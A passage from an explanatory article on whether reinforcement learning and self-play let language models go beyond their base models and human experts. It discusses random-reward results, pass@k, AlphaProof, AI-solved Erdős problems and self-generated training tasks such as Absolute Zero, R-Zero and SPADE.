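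**Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data already included MATH-500 problems.** Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the reward experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random rewards, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards cause the model to retrieve memorized answers.

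**Strong models benefit from almost any training.** On this account, the bias in GRPO is too small to explain the gains, which also appear in some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports that its training problems are not in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, so the model is less likely to have memorised those problems. Its scores can still be misleading if it has memorised the test.

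These explanations can all be partly right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests using random rewards as a measuring tool, since any improvement they bring must come from something the model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat showing the model a few worked examples in its prompt, a comparison that takes even less compute.

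Correct rewards still did better than random ones on MATH-500, and only correct rewards worked reliably on the new arithmetic problems, so the effect of random rewards does not account for all the gains from this kind of training. But a higher score on an old test, especially from a Qwen model, is weak evidence that a model has learned to reason.

### How much can pass@k show?

Success after hundreds of attempts may be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts, 64% within 1,024, and almost all within the 8,192 that Wu and colleagues allowed on AIME. Language models do not guess evenly across all 1,000 numbers, but a base model gives more varied answers than a trained one, so it has more chances to be right by accident.

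To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. On AIME, they first removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems that each model solved, they found at least one valid solution for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. They saw the same overall pattern in programming, where guessing will almost never produce code that passes every test. So guessing probably doesn't explain the whole result, though it makes scores from thousands of attempts at AIME hard to trust.

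Memorised answers create a similar problem. If a base model has seen a test during pretraining, it may occasionally recall an answer that it could not work out, and pass@k will count this as ability. Many of these studies use Qwen models and well-known tests, so they may overestimate what the base models could do by reasoning.

A model that genuinely solves a problem once in 256 attempts may still be of little use, because someone has to find the right answer among the 255 wrong ones. This is easy when a proof assistant can check the answers, but hard for a medical question. A model that answers correctly the first time is far more useful, even if its base model could have found the answer after many attempts.

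It is also unclear whether these results apply to the strongest systems. The largest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and their own training run lasted 450 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was about 20 times as large and trained for more than 20 times as many steps. Training can bring out more abilities in a larger base model, and a longer run allows more time for the model to build new abilities or lose variety. Most leading laboratories do not release matching models from before and after reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot check which effect is stronger.

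Training could take a language model past human level even if the model stays within the base model's limits. If a base model can solve a problem that most experts cannot, but only once in a thousand attempts, training that makes this success routine could produce a system that outperforms them. The limit would then depend on how much the base model learned from human writing.

### Why AlphaGo Zero was different

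In a very loose sense, even AlphaGo Zero only made existing behaviour more likely. Its original random network gave every legal move some probability, so it could have played a superhuman game by chance. But if that took 100 particular moves, each with a 1 in 250 chance, it would happen about once in 10²⁴⁰ games. Language models also give some probability to every possible text, as Wu and colleagues point out. So the claim that a base model "could already do it" is only meaningful for a realistic number of attempts.

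By that standard, AlphaGo Zero clearly gained new ability. Yue and colleagues suggest that this may be harder for language models because they have to start from pretraining, which restricts what they try. Answers very unlike what the base model normally writes are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training tends to favour familiar approaches.

An unusual move in Go can still lead to a win, and AlphaGo Zero's search could find good moves that its network underrated. GRPO has no comparable source of better answers when every attempt fails. Yue and colleagues think better exploration might help, and that letting models act over several steps and learn from the consequences might too. Cai and colleagues relied on a teacher to write the missing solutions.

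## Where have such systems gone past human experts?

The strongest cases outside games come from mathematics and algorithm design, where a computer can often check a result that nobody knows how to find. A system can surpass experts there by outscoring them on problems with known answers or by finding something no person had found, and it can do either without the other. A top competition contestant may never prove a new theorem, and a system that attempts thousands of open problems may solve some that experts had barely tried without being better than them at mathematics.

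### Searching for algorithms

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, which are square grids of numbers, takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. Applied twice, his method handles 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) turned the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game. The position is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that encodes the multiplication task. Each move subtracts a pattern that stands for one multiplication and loses the player one point, and the game ends when only zeros remain. For 4 × 4 matrices, AlphaTensor finished in 47 moves and so found a method with 47 multiplications, though it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

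AlphaTensor used a version of AlphaZero's search and training. Its network was trained on its own games and on artificial examples built from random moves, with no human text, so its discovery of a method that no person had found was mostly due to reinforcement learning with search. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, also credit the AlphaZero family with faster sorting algorithms, which a related system called AlphaDev found.

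In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It keeps a collection of candidate programs and their scores. A language model suggests changes to some of the better programs, software runs and scores each new version, and the best versions are used in the next round. The language model's parameters stay the same throughout. Reinforcement learning may have helped to build that model, but a new discovery is not in itself evidence of reinforcement learning, because a fixed model can be enough if it makes a great many attempts and a reliable checker scores them.

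### How AlphaProof turns proof into a game

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, applied AlphaZero's method to mathematical proof. It works in Lean, a proof assistant in which users apply tactics, short commands that change what remains to be proved. For example, one tactic splits the task of proving "P and Q" into proving P and proving Q. When nothing remains to be proved, a core program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

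For AlphaProof, the position is the list of facts and goals that Lean displays, and a move is a line of text containing a tactic. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which favours short proofs. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs, and a tree search uses both to choose what to try. If a tactic splits a goal into parts that need three and seven more tactics, the value of the position is −7 because only the longer part counts. The search gives priority to the part that looks harder.

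Tree search failed to improve DeepSeek's model, which reasoned in ordinary text. Lean makes the search easier because it separates a proof into steps and checks each one. The possible tactics are still endless, so AlphaProof considers only a sample of those its network suggests, and samples more in promising positions.

### Where the problems came from

Self-play in Go produces new positions from a single starting board, but a prover needs statements to prove, and people had written few of them in Lean. Hubert and colleagues had a Gemini model translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing many versions of each and about 80 million statements in total. The translations were often wrong. On 50 sample problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, a single attempt was right 60% of the time. AlphaProof could still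 learn from a mistranslation, because it tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and disproving a false statement is also useful practice.

Before reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's network learned to predict 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning then used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). In this stage, the network trained on proofs and disproofs found by its own searches, with human proofs making up 10% of the mix. Training favoured problems that AlphaProof had solved on some recent attempts and failed on others.

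For the hardest problems, **test-time reinforcement learning** repeats the process on a single target problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the target together until it proves the target or reaches its compute limit.

### How much did each stage add?

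Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates:

| Method | Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
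| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The main stage of reinforcement learning clearly improved AlphaProof. By the end of that stage, it solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions did not reach that level even with far more search. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern in language models, where the base model caught up with the trained one when it had enough attempts.

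The benefit of training on variants is harder to judge, because it also used far more computing. The longest search in the table used 360 times as much computing as the shortest and solved 10.5 percentage points more of the Olympiad problems. The longest training on variants used 1,000 times as much as the longest search and added another 14.6 points. If search had kept gaining at the same rate for every tenfold increase in computing, it would have added about 12 points. Search may well level off before reaching that much computing, but the figures don't show how much of the gain came from learning.

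With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind stopped training AlphaProof and fixed its settings before the 2024 Olympiad, so the general training could not have included the contest problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones. In quick searches, it disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1, but only 7% for problem 6.

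AlphaProof then proved problems 1, 2 and 6, after training on variants of each for two to three days. Only five human contestants solved problem 6. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions by the official rules and gave every solved problem full marks. The total was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2024) presented this result as the first time an AI system had reached silver-medal level.

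So AlphaProof did not outperform the best human contestants, who are still at school, even though it had days to work instead of hours. Its results are better evidence that reinforcement learning can build mathematical skill than that it can exceed human skill. Later systems did better on similar tests. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad by combining tree search with informal reasoning. Two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam.

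### From known answers to open problems

General-purpose language models improved too. *FrontierMath*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes models at the end of 2025 as solving problems designed so that only top experts could do them. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in September 2026 on an index that combines mathematical tests.

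Those tests have known answers. To see what models could do on problems without known answers, researchers turned to the questions posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists these problems on a website and marks which remain open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

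In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a flat arrangement can be exactly one unit apart. This was the first famous problem solved by such a system. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

An announcement of this kind leaves out the problems the model failed to solve, so Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed a list in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures whose solutions he judged would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, and an offline library of mathematics papers up to 2022. A model had to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A separate checker made sure that the model had not changed the statement or assumed the result.

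Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

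Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can fall below any such fraction, however small, if the set is large enough.

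Astra also made 172 further attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and resolved none of them. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running record of the list, shows that the number of solved conjectures had risen to 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them solved in a single release of proofs from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published that release on 6 October 2026, with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.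 That is about one family for every 11 problems, but it is not a success rate because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. The rest depend on human readers, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow quotes OpenAI's warning that some "could have issues". His *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists over 100 of the families and marks those that have been formalised. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors,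 possibly serious ones.

A Lean proof settles whether an argument is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about ten earlier results from Astra. Two of OpenAI's most publicised claims show how much this check can matter.

- **Navier–Stokes.** In September, OpenAI announced a solution to this famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.
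- **Yang–Mills.** In October, OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists. It left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of physicists, who later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless further properties are also proved.

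The evidence is strongest for the unit distance result, which outside experts have read, and for the five Erdős conjectures that Astra resolved in Epoch's attempts, where people outside OpenAI controlled the statements and the checking. The Lean proofs in the October release are probably valid, but someone still has to check that the statement each one proves matches the claim. Nobody yet knows how many of the manuscripts without Lean proofs are right.

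### How much of this comes from reinforcement learning?

OpenAI has published very little about how it trained these models. It says the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system trained specifically for mathematics. That does not rule out reinforcement learning, which is usually part of training such models.

A new model may succeed where an old one failed because its pretraining data included more papers, it was trained on more problems, or it had more computing time to produce an answer. Outsiders cannot separate these causes without access to matched models from before and after reinforcement learning.

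*FrontierMath Erdős* does rule out some explanations for Astra's lead. The models had the same tools and the same budget, so Astra didn't win by using more computing. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because Astra resolved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each for under $300, while the other four models failed at both. Something in Astra itself made the difference, but the results don't show whether it was size, pretraining or reinforcement learning. They also don't show whether an older model would have solved the same problems in a thousand attempts, which is the question behind the dispute over pass@k.

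Results also depend on how much computing a system uses during the attempt. Astra resolved problems 548 and 571 only once in three attempts, at more than $300 each, so with a smaller budget the same training would have looked less effective.

It is also hard to say how new the results are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to recognise a significant new idea. A model trained on most of the literature is well placed to find such changes, and that advantage could come from pretraining. In the Navier–Stokes case, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI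 denies this.

Despite these doubts, the checked results show that a system that starts by imitating human text can find things people have not. The evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause is weaker. It led to discoveries in a narrow game with AlphaTensor, and it greatly improved AlphaProof, a prover that began with human examples. It probably contributed to Astra too, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

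### Who chose the questions?

In all of Epoch's tests, people chose the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not the ability to find them, which is harder in much of mathematics. But several mathematicians suggested to *Scientific American* that the model itself had posed some of the questions in the October manuscripts. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked.

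## Can a model write its own training tasks?

AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved along with it, but a fixed list of questions doesn't get harder as a language model learns. To keep up the supply of suitable problems, researchers have had two copies of a model play a game in words, or had a model write its own exercises. (For AlphaProof, a separate model did the writing.)

### Negotiating with a copy

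*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) used a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls, and each player knows only their own values for the items. They exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items they want. If the lists fit together, each player scores the value of their items. Otherwise both score zero.

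The researchers changed how much the players' interests conflict by changing one number, λ:

reward = own points + λ × other player's points

The game is fully cooperative when λ = 1 and semi-competitive when λ = 0. When λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss, as in Go. In each of up to ten rounds, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, and the researchers then trained it on only the dialogues that scored above average.

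| Game | Score with a copy, before and after | Score with people, before and best after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

In the strictly competitive game, self-play scores always average zero, so the researchers tested the model against GPT-4 instead and found no improvement. This is the opposite of what theory suggests, since the guarantees for self-play apply to strictly competitive games.

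GPT-3.5 probably improved mostly by learning to complete the game. Before training, it reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games, and after training it did so in more than 90% of the cooperative and semi-competitive games. Liao and colleagues saw little sign that it had learned negotiating strategy. Training on 300 games between people raised its semi-competitive score with human partners to 4.8, about as much as self-play did. In the strictly competitive game, a player can always get zero by refusing to agree, so two good players have no reason to make a deal. The failure in that game is therefore weak evidence about other competitive language games.

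### Absolute Zero: programs as exercises

Deal or No Deal never becomes a different game, however well the model plays. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model write new programming exercises and solve them. As the *proposer*, the model writes a short program and an input. Python runs the program and supplies the output. As the *solver*, the same model then tries one of three types of task:

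- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. Python also tests it on examples that the solver has not seen.

In one abduction task, the solver had to find an input that made a program return 1. The program took a list of numbers and a target, computed the list's running totals, and returned a total that a later one exceeded by exactly the target. The solver tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, but the running totals were 1 and 3, which differ by 2. Several attempts later it tried 2, −1, 1 with the same target. The totals were 2, 1 and 2, so the last exceeded the one before it by 1, and the program returned 1. The proposer had used a different input, but any input that produces the required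 output counts as correct.

Python rejects a proposed program if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs when run twice. For each valid task, the solver makes several attempts, and its success rate, *s*, determines the proposer's reward:

- reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- reward = 1 − s otherwise

When the solver gets a task right on some attempts but not all, the proposer's reward is the fraction of attempts that fail, so it gets 0.875 if the solver is right once in eight attempts and 0.125 if the solver is right seven times. The proposer gets nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The solver gets 1 for a right answer, and both roles lose points for badly formatted responses.

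The proposer can also earn this reward when the solver succeeds only by luck. Suppose the output is a digit that the solver can't work out. If the solver guesses correctly once in ten attempts, the proposer gets a reward of 0.9 for a task that taught the solver nothing.

### How much did Absolute Zero gain?

Zhao and colleagues compared their model with others that started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and learned from problems that people had collected:

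| Model | Collected training examples | Coding | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, untrained | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero had the best average because it did well in both mathematics and code, but some models trained on mathematics problems were better at mathematics. Its mathematics scores improved even though it had practised only on code. Gains also grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

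These results are far from showing that self-written tasks are better than human ones. Starting from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero averaged 46.8, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version averaged 46.7. Some Qwen models also improve with random rewards, so part of the gain may come from behavior the models had already learned. On Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero added 3.2 points, while a method that used collected problems added 4.5.

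It is also unclear how much the proposer's reward helped. When the researchers trained the solver but only prompted the proposer, the average score fell by just 1.4 points. It fell by 3 points when they removed examples of past tasks from the proposer's prompt, and by 3.5 when the proposer wrote only deduction tasks. Task variety seems to have mattered more than training the proposer to find the right difficulty.

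### R-Zero: questions without a checker

Absolute Zero needs tasks that a computer can run, but R-Zero, another system from 2025, uses questions in ordinary language. One copy of a model, the *challenger*, writes the questions, and another, the *solver*, answers each one several times. R-Zero then treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give the challenger's reward as:

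reward = 1 − 2 × |s − ½| − penalty for repeated questions

Here *s* is the share of answers that match the most common one, and the reward is highest when *s* is one half. Suppose the solver answers a question eight times, giving 12 four times, 15 twice, and something else twice. The challenger gets the full reward. If the correct answer is 15, training still makes the solver more likely to answer 12, and later questions may build on the mistake. Yu and colleagues call this gradual move away from the truth *concept drift*. Running the problem as Python code would have caught the error, but R-Zero has no independent check on its answers.

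Models trained with R-Zero improved at first and then levelled off. Its questions also became less varied, with one measure of variety falling from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The measure later rose, mainly because the questions had become much longer and so contained more distinct pairs of words. The questions also got harder, which the researchers attribute to their length rather than to deeper reasoning.

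The proposed remedy, R-Few, adds a small number of human examples, either 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The challenger gets up to five of these examples before it writes a question. The solver trains on both human and generated questions, concentrating on those of medium difficulty. With R-Few, the length and variety of the generated questions stayed steady.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, average of nine tests | Qwen3-8B, average of nine tests |
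|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the human questions, R-Few did slightly better than training on all of them for the larger model, but clearly worse for the smaller one. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the 5% alone, so some of R-Few's gain may come from ordinary learning from human examples. SPICE, which takes its questions and answers from existing documents, also beat R-Zero on average. Both results suggest that a model needs material from outside its own training loop.

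### Language Self-Play: when a question is too hard

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to general instructions, which often have no single right answer. A separate reward model scores the solver's responses, and the challenger's reward is the negative of the solver's average score, so the game is zero-sum, like Go.

But a challenger, unlike a Go player, can win by making the task impossible. After 1,000 training steps, the challenger's prompts included one for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver's response described this as "highly challenging, if not impossible" but still included a design. It gave the water pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the true figure is about 11 times.

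Some early runs degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code didn't help. Kuba and colleagues therefore gave both players a second score, the original model's rating of how clear and useful each exchange was. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

Self-play produced modest gains for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model's answers beat the original's in 40.6% of comparisons. The original would win about a third against itself, because many comparisons are ties. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a collection of instructions reached 40.9%. Self-play after that training raised the win rate to 43.1%, but results got worse on a set of typical chatbot requests.

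Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that, without verifiable rewards, the upper limit on performance is "related to the judgement quality of the utilized reward model". They say human knowledge of the physical world also limits performance. Training on more self-written prompts won't correct the mistake in the submarine design if the reward model doesn't detect it.

### SPADE: writing whole environments

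In **SPADE**, published in August 2026, a model writes complete interactive environments. Each is a Python program that responds to the model's actions and checks whether the model has succeeded. Some are puzzle games, and others simulate software tools, such as a database that the model must search and update.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, dealt with impossible tasks by having the designer write a hint for each environment. The same model then plays with and without the hint:

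designer's reward = average score with the hint − average score without it

The difference between the model's scores with and without the hint is small if the task is so easy that the model doesn't need the hint, or so hard that the hint doesn't help, and large when the model can succeed with a little guidance. A hint that gives away too much can also produce a large difference. In one published example, the average score rose from 0 to 1 with a hint that, by the researchers' account, gave away the method almost outright. In practice, the hint determined only 40% of the reward. The other 60% favoured environments that the model won about half the time.

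To keep the tasks varied, the designer also reads a sample from 15,000 documents on mathematics and science, or on code for the tool environments. It keeps a memory of earlier environments that earned high rewards. Liu and colleagues tested these parts with puzzle games and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Training | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
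| SPADE without the memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the memory or training the designer | 40.5 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| 400 environments built by people | 53.0 |

Without the documents, the designer wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Bad self-written tasks can also leave a model worse than when it started, as happened without the memory or the designer's training. Even in the full system, only about a third of the environments late in training were of useful difficulty, meaning that the model won between 20% and 80% of its games.

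Most of the improvement came on puzzles similar to the training games. On two years of AIME, the gains were only 1.3 and 0.9 points. For SPADE and its variants, the researchers chose the version of the model that did best on these same eight tests, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high.

The designer writes the program that grades each task, so a mistake in that program leads to incorrect rewards. Automatic checks remove environments that fail to run, but a program can run without crashing and still reward the wrong thing.

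### Starting from random weights

The systems described so far all start with a model trained on a vast amount of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) starts with random parameters, as AlphaGo Zero did. One small network, the *generator*, writes programs in a very simple programming language. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store files. A second network, the *learner*, tries to predict each byte from the ones before it.

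The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. But random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be, and they contain nothing to learn. Their solution compares two directions:

reward = |(change that would affect prediction of this sequence) · (learner's recent change)|

Each bracket is a list of numbers, one for each of the learner's parameters, and the dot multiplies the matching numbers from the two lists and adds the results. (The full formula also scales each parameter.) The reward is large when a sequence involves the kind of pattern the learner has recently been learning. It should be close to zero for patterns the learner has mastered, and for noise, which pulls the parameters in unrelated directions.

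The learner had not trained on real text, images, speech or music, but it got steadily better at predicting them as the researchers used more computing power. A learner trained on randomly chosen programs improved much more slowly. Within 512 rounds, the generator had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these in 164 million random programs. On text and code, however, training on human-designed artificial grammars worked better than self-play.

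This is the closest language-model counterpart to AlphaGo Zero's starting point, but it is far from a useful language model. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used real text and DNA to choose the training settings. A model can learn general patterns such as repetition and nesting from programs, but not facts such as Paris being the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues agree that such facts have to come from contact with the world.

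### What do people still supply?

None of these studies shows a model passing human experts, and people still do a good deal of the work in every system. They design the training method and supply at least the following:

| System | What decides whether an answer is good? | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | The rules of the game | The game and a pretrained model |
| Absolute Zero | Python | A pretrained model, the three task types, the prompts and one optional starting program |
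| R-Zero | The solver's most common answer | A pretrained model and the prompts |
| R-Few | The solver's most common answer, plus human examples | The same as R-Zero, plus 1–5% of a collection of questions |
| Language Self-Play | A reward model and the original model's ratings | A model already trained to follow instructions, the reward model and the rating criteria |
| SPADE | Programs that the model writes | A pretrained model, 15,000 documents, the prompts and the list of skills to practise |
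| Self-play pretraining | The next byte of a program's output | The programming language, and real data for choosing settings |

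## Can a model's own judgement serve as the reward?

AlphaGo Zero's reward came from the rules of Go, and Absolute Zero's came from running Python. No rule or program can determine whether a letter is tactful or an explanation is clear. A language model may still recognise a good answer, so researchers have tried using its own judgements, or the agreement among its answers, as the reward.

### Amplification and distillation

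Soon after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, described its training as two alternating steps. In **amplification**, a search uses the network many times to find a better move than the network would choose alone. In **distillation**, the network learns to choose that move without searching.

Christiano thought the same cycle could work without a reward if something other than a search did the amplifying. A person with several assistants can usually do more than the same person alone. A person could therefore direct several copies of a model, and the model could learn to match what the whole group produced. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call this **iterated amplification**:

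1. A person receives a question and splits it into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that final answer directly.

The model's first answers are random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help, and the model learns to answer those. The person can then give it the simple parts of slightly harder questions, and the range of questions it can answer grows. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

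The researchers tested the method on five computing puzzles. In one, a rule sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the model has to work out where a number ends up after up to 64 applications. This problem splits easily because applying the rule 64 times is the same as applying it 32 times and then 32 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computing. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

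However, a program written by the researchers, rather than a person, split up the problems. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore don't show whether people can split up real problems this way. The program's splits were also always correct, so in practice it defined the right answer much as the rules of Go define a win.

Errors are a greater danger in iterated amplification, where a person splits a question into smaller ones, than in AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's search could misjudge a position, but every game ended in a real win or loss that helped correct the network. Iterated amplification has no such correction, so the model learns any mistake in a small answer and repeats it wherever that answer is needed. If a question depends on 64 small answers, each with a 99% chance of being right, all of them will be right only 53% of the time.

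### Constitutional AI: judging by written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used a model's judgement to replace one kind of human feedback. They wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, so they wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had a model apply them.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful receives a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi. In the published example, it recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to point out anything harmful or illegal in its answer and to rewrite the answer. In the new version, the model declines and explains that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy. The model revises each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. A pretrained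 model then learns to imitate the revised answers.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request. A feedback model compares them using one principle, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probability it gives each answer, say 80% for the first, becomes a training target for a preference model, which then provides the reward for reinforcement learning. Training on these probabilities worked much better than training only on which answer won.

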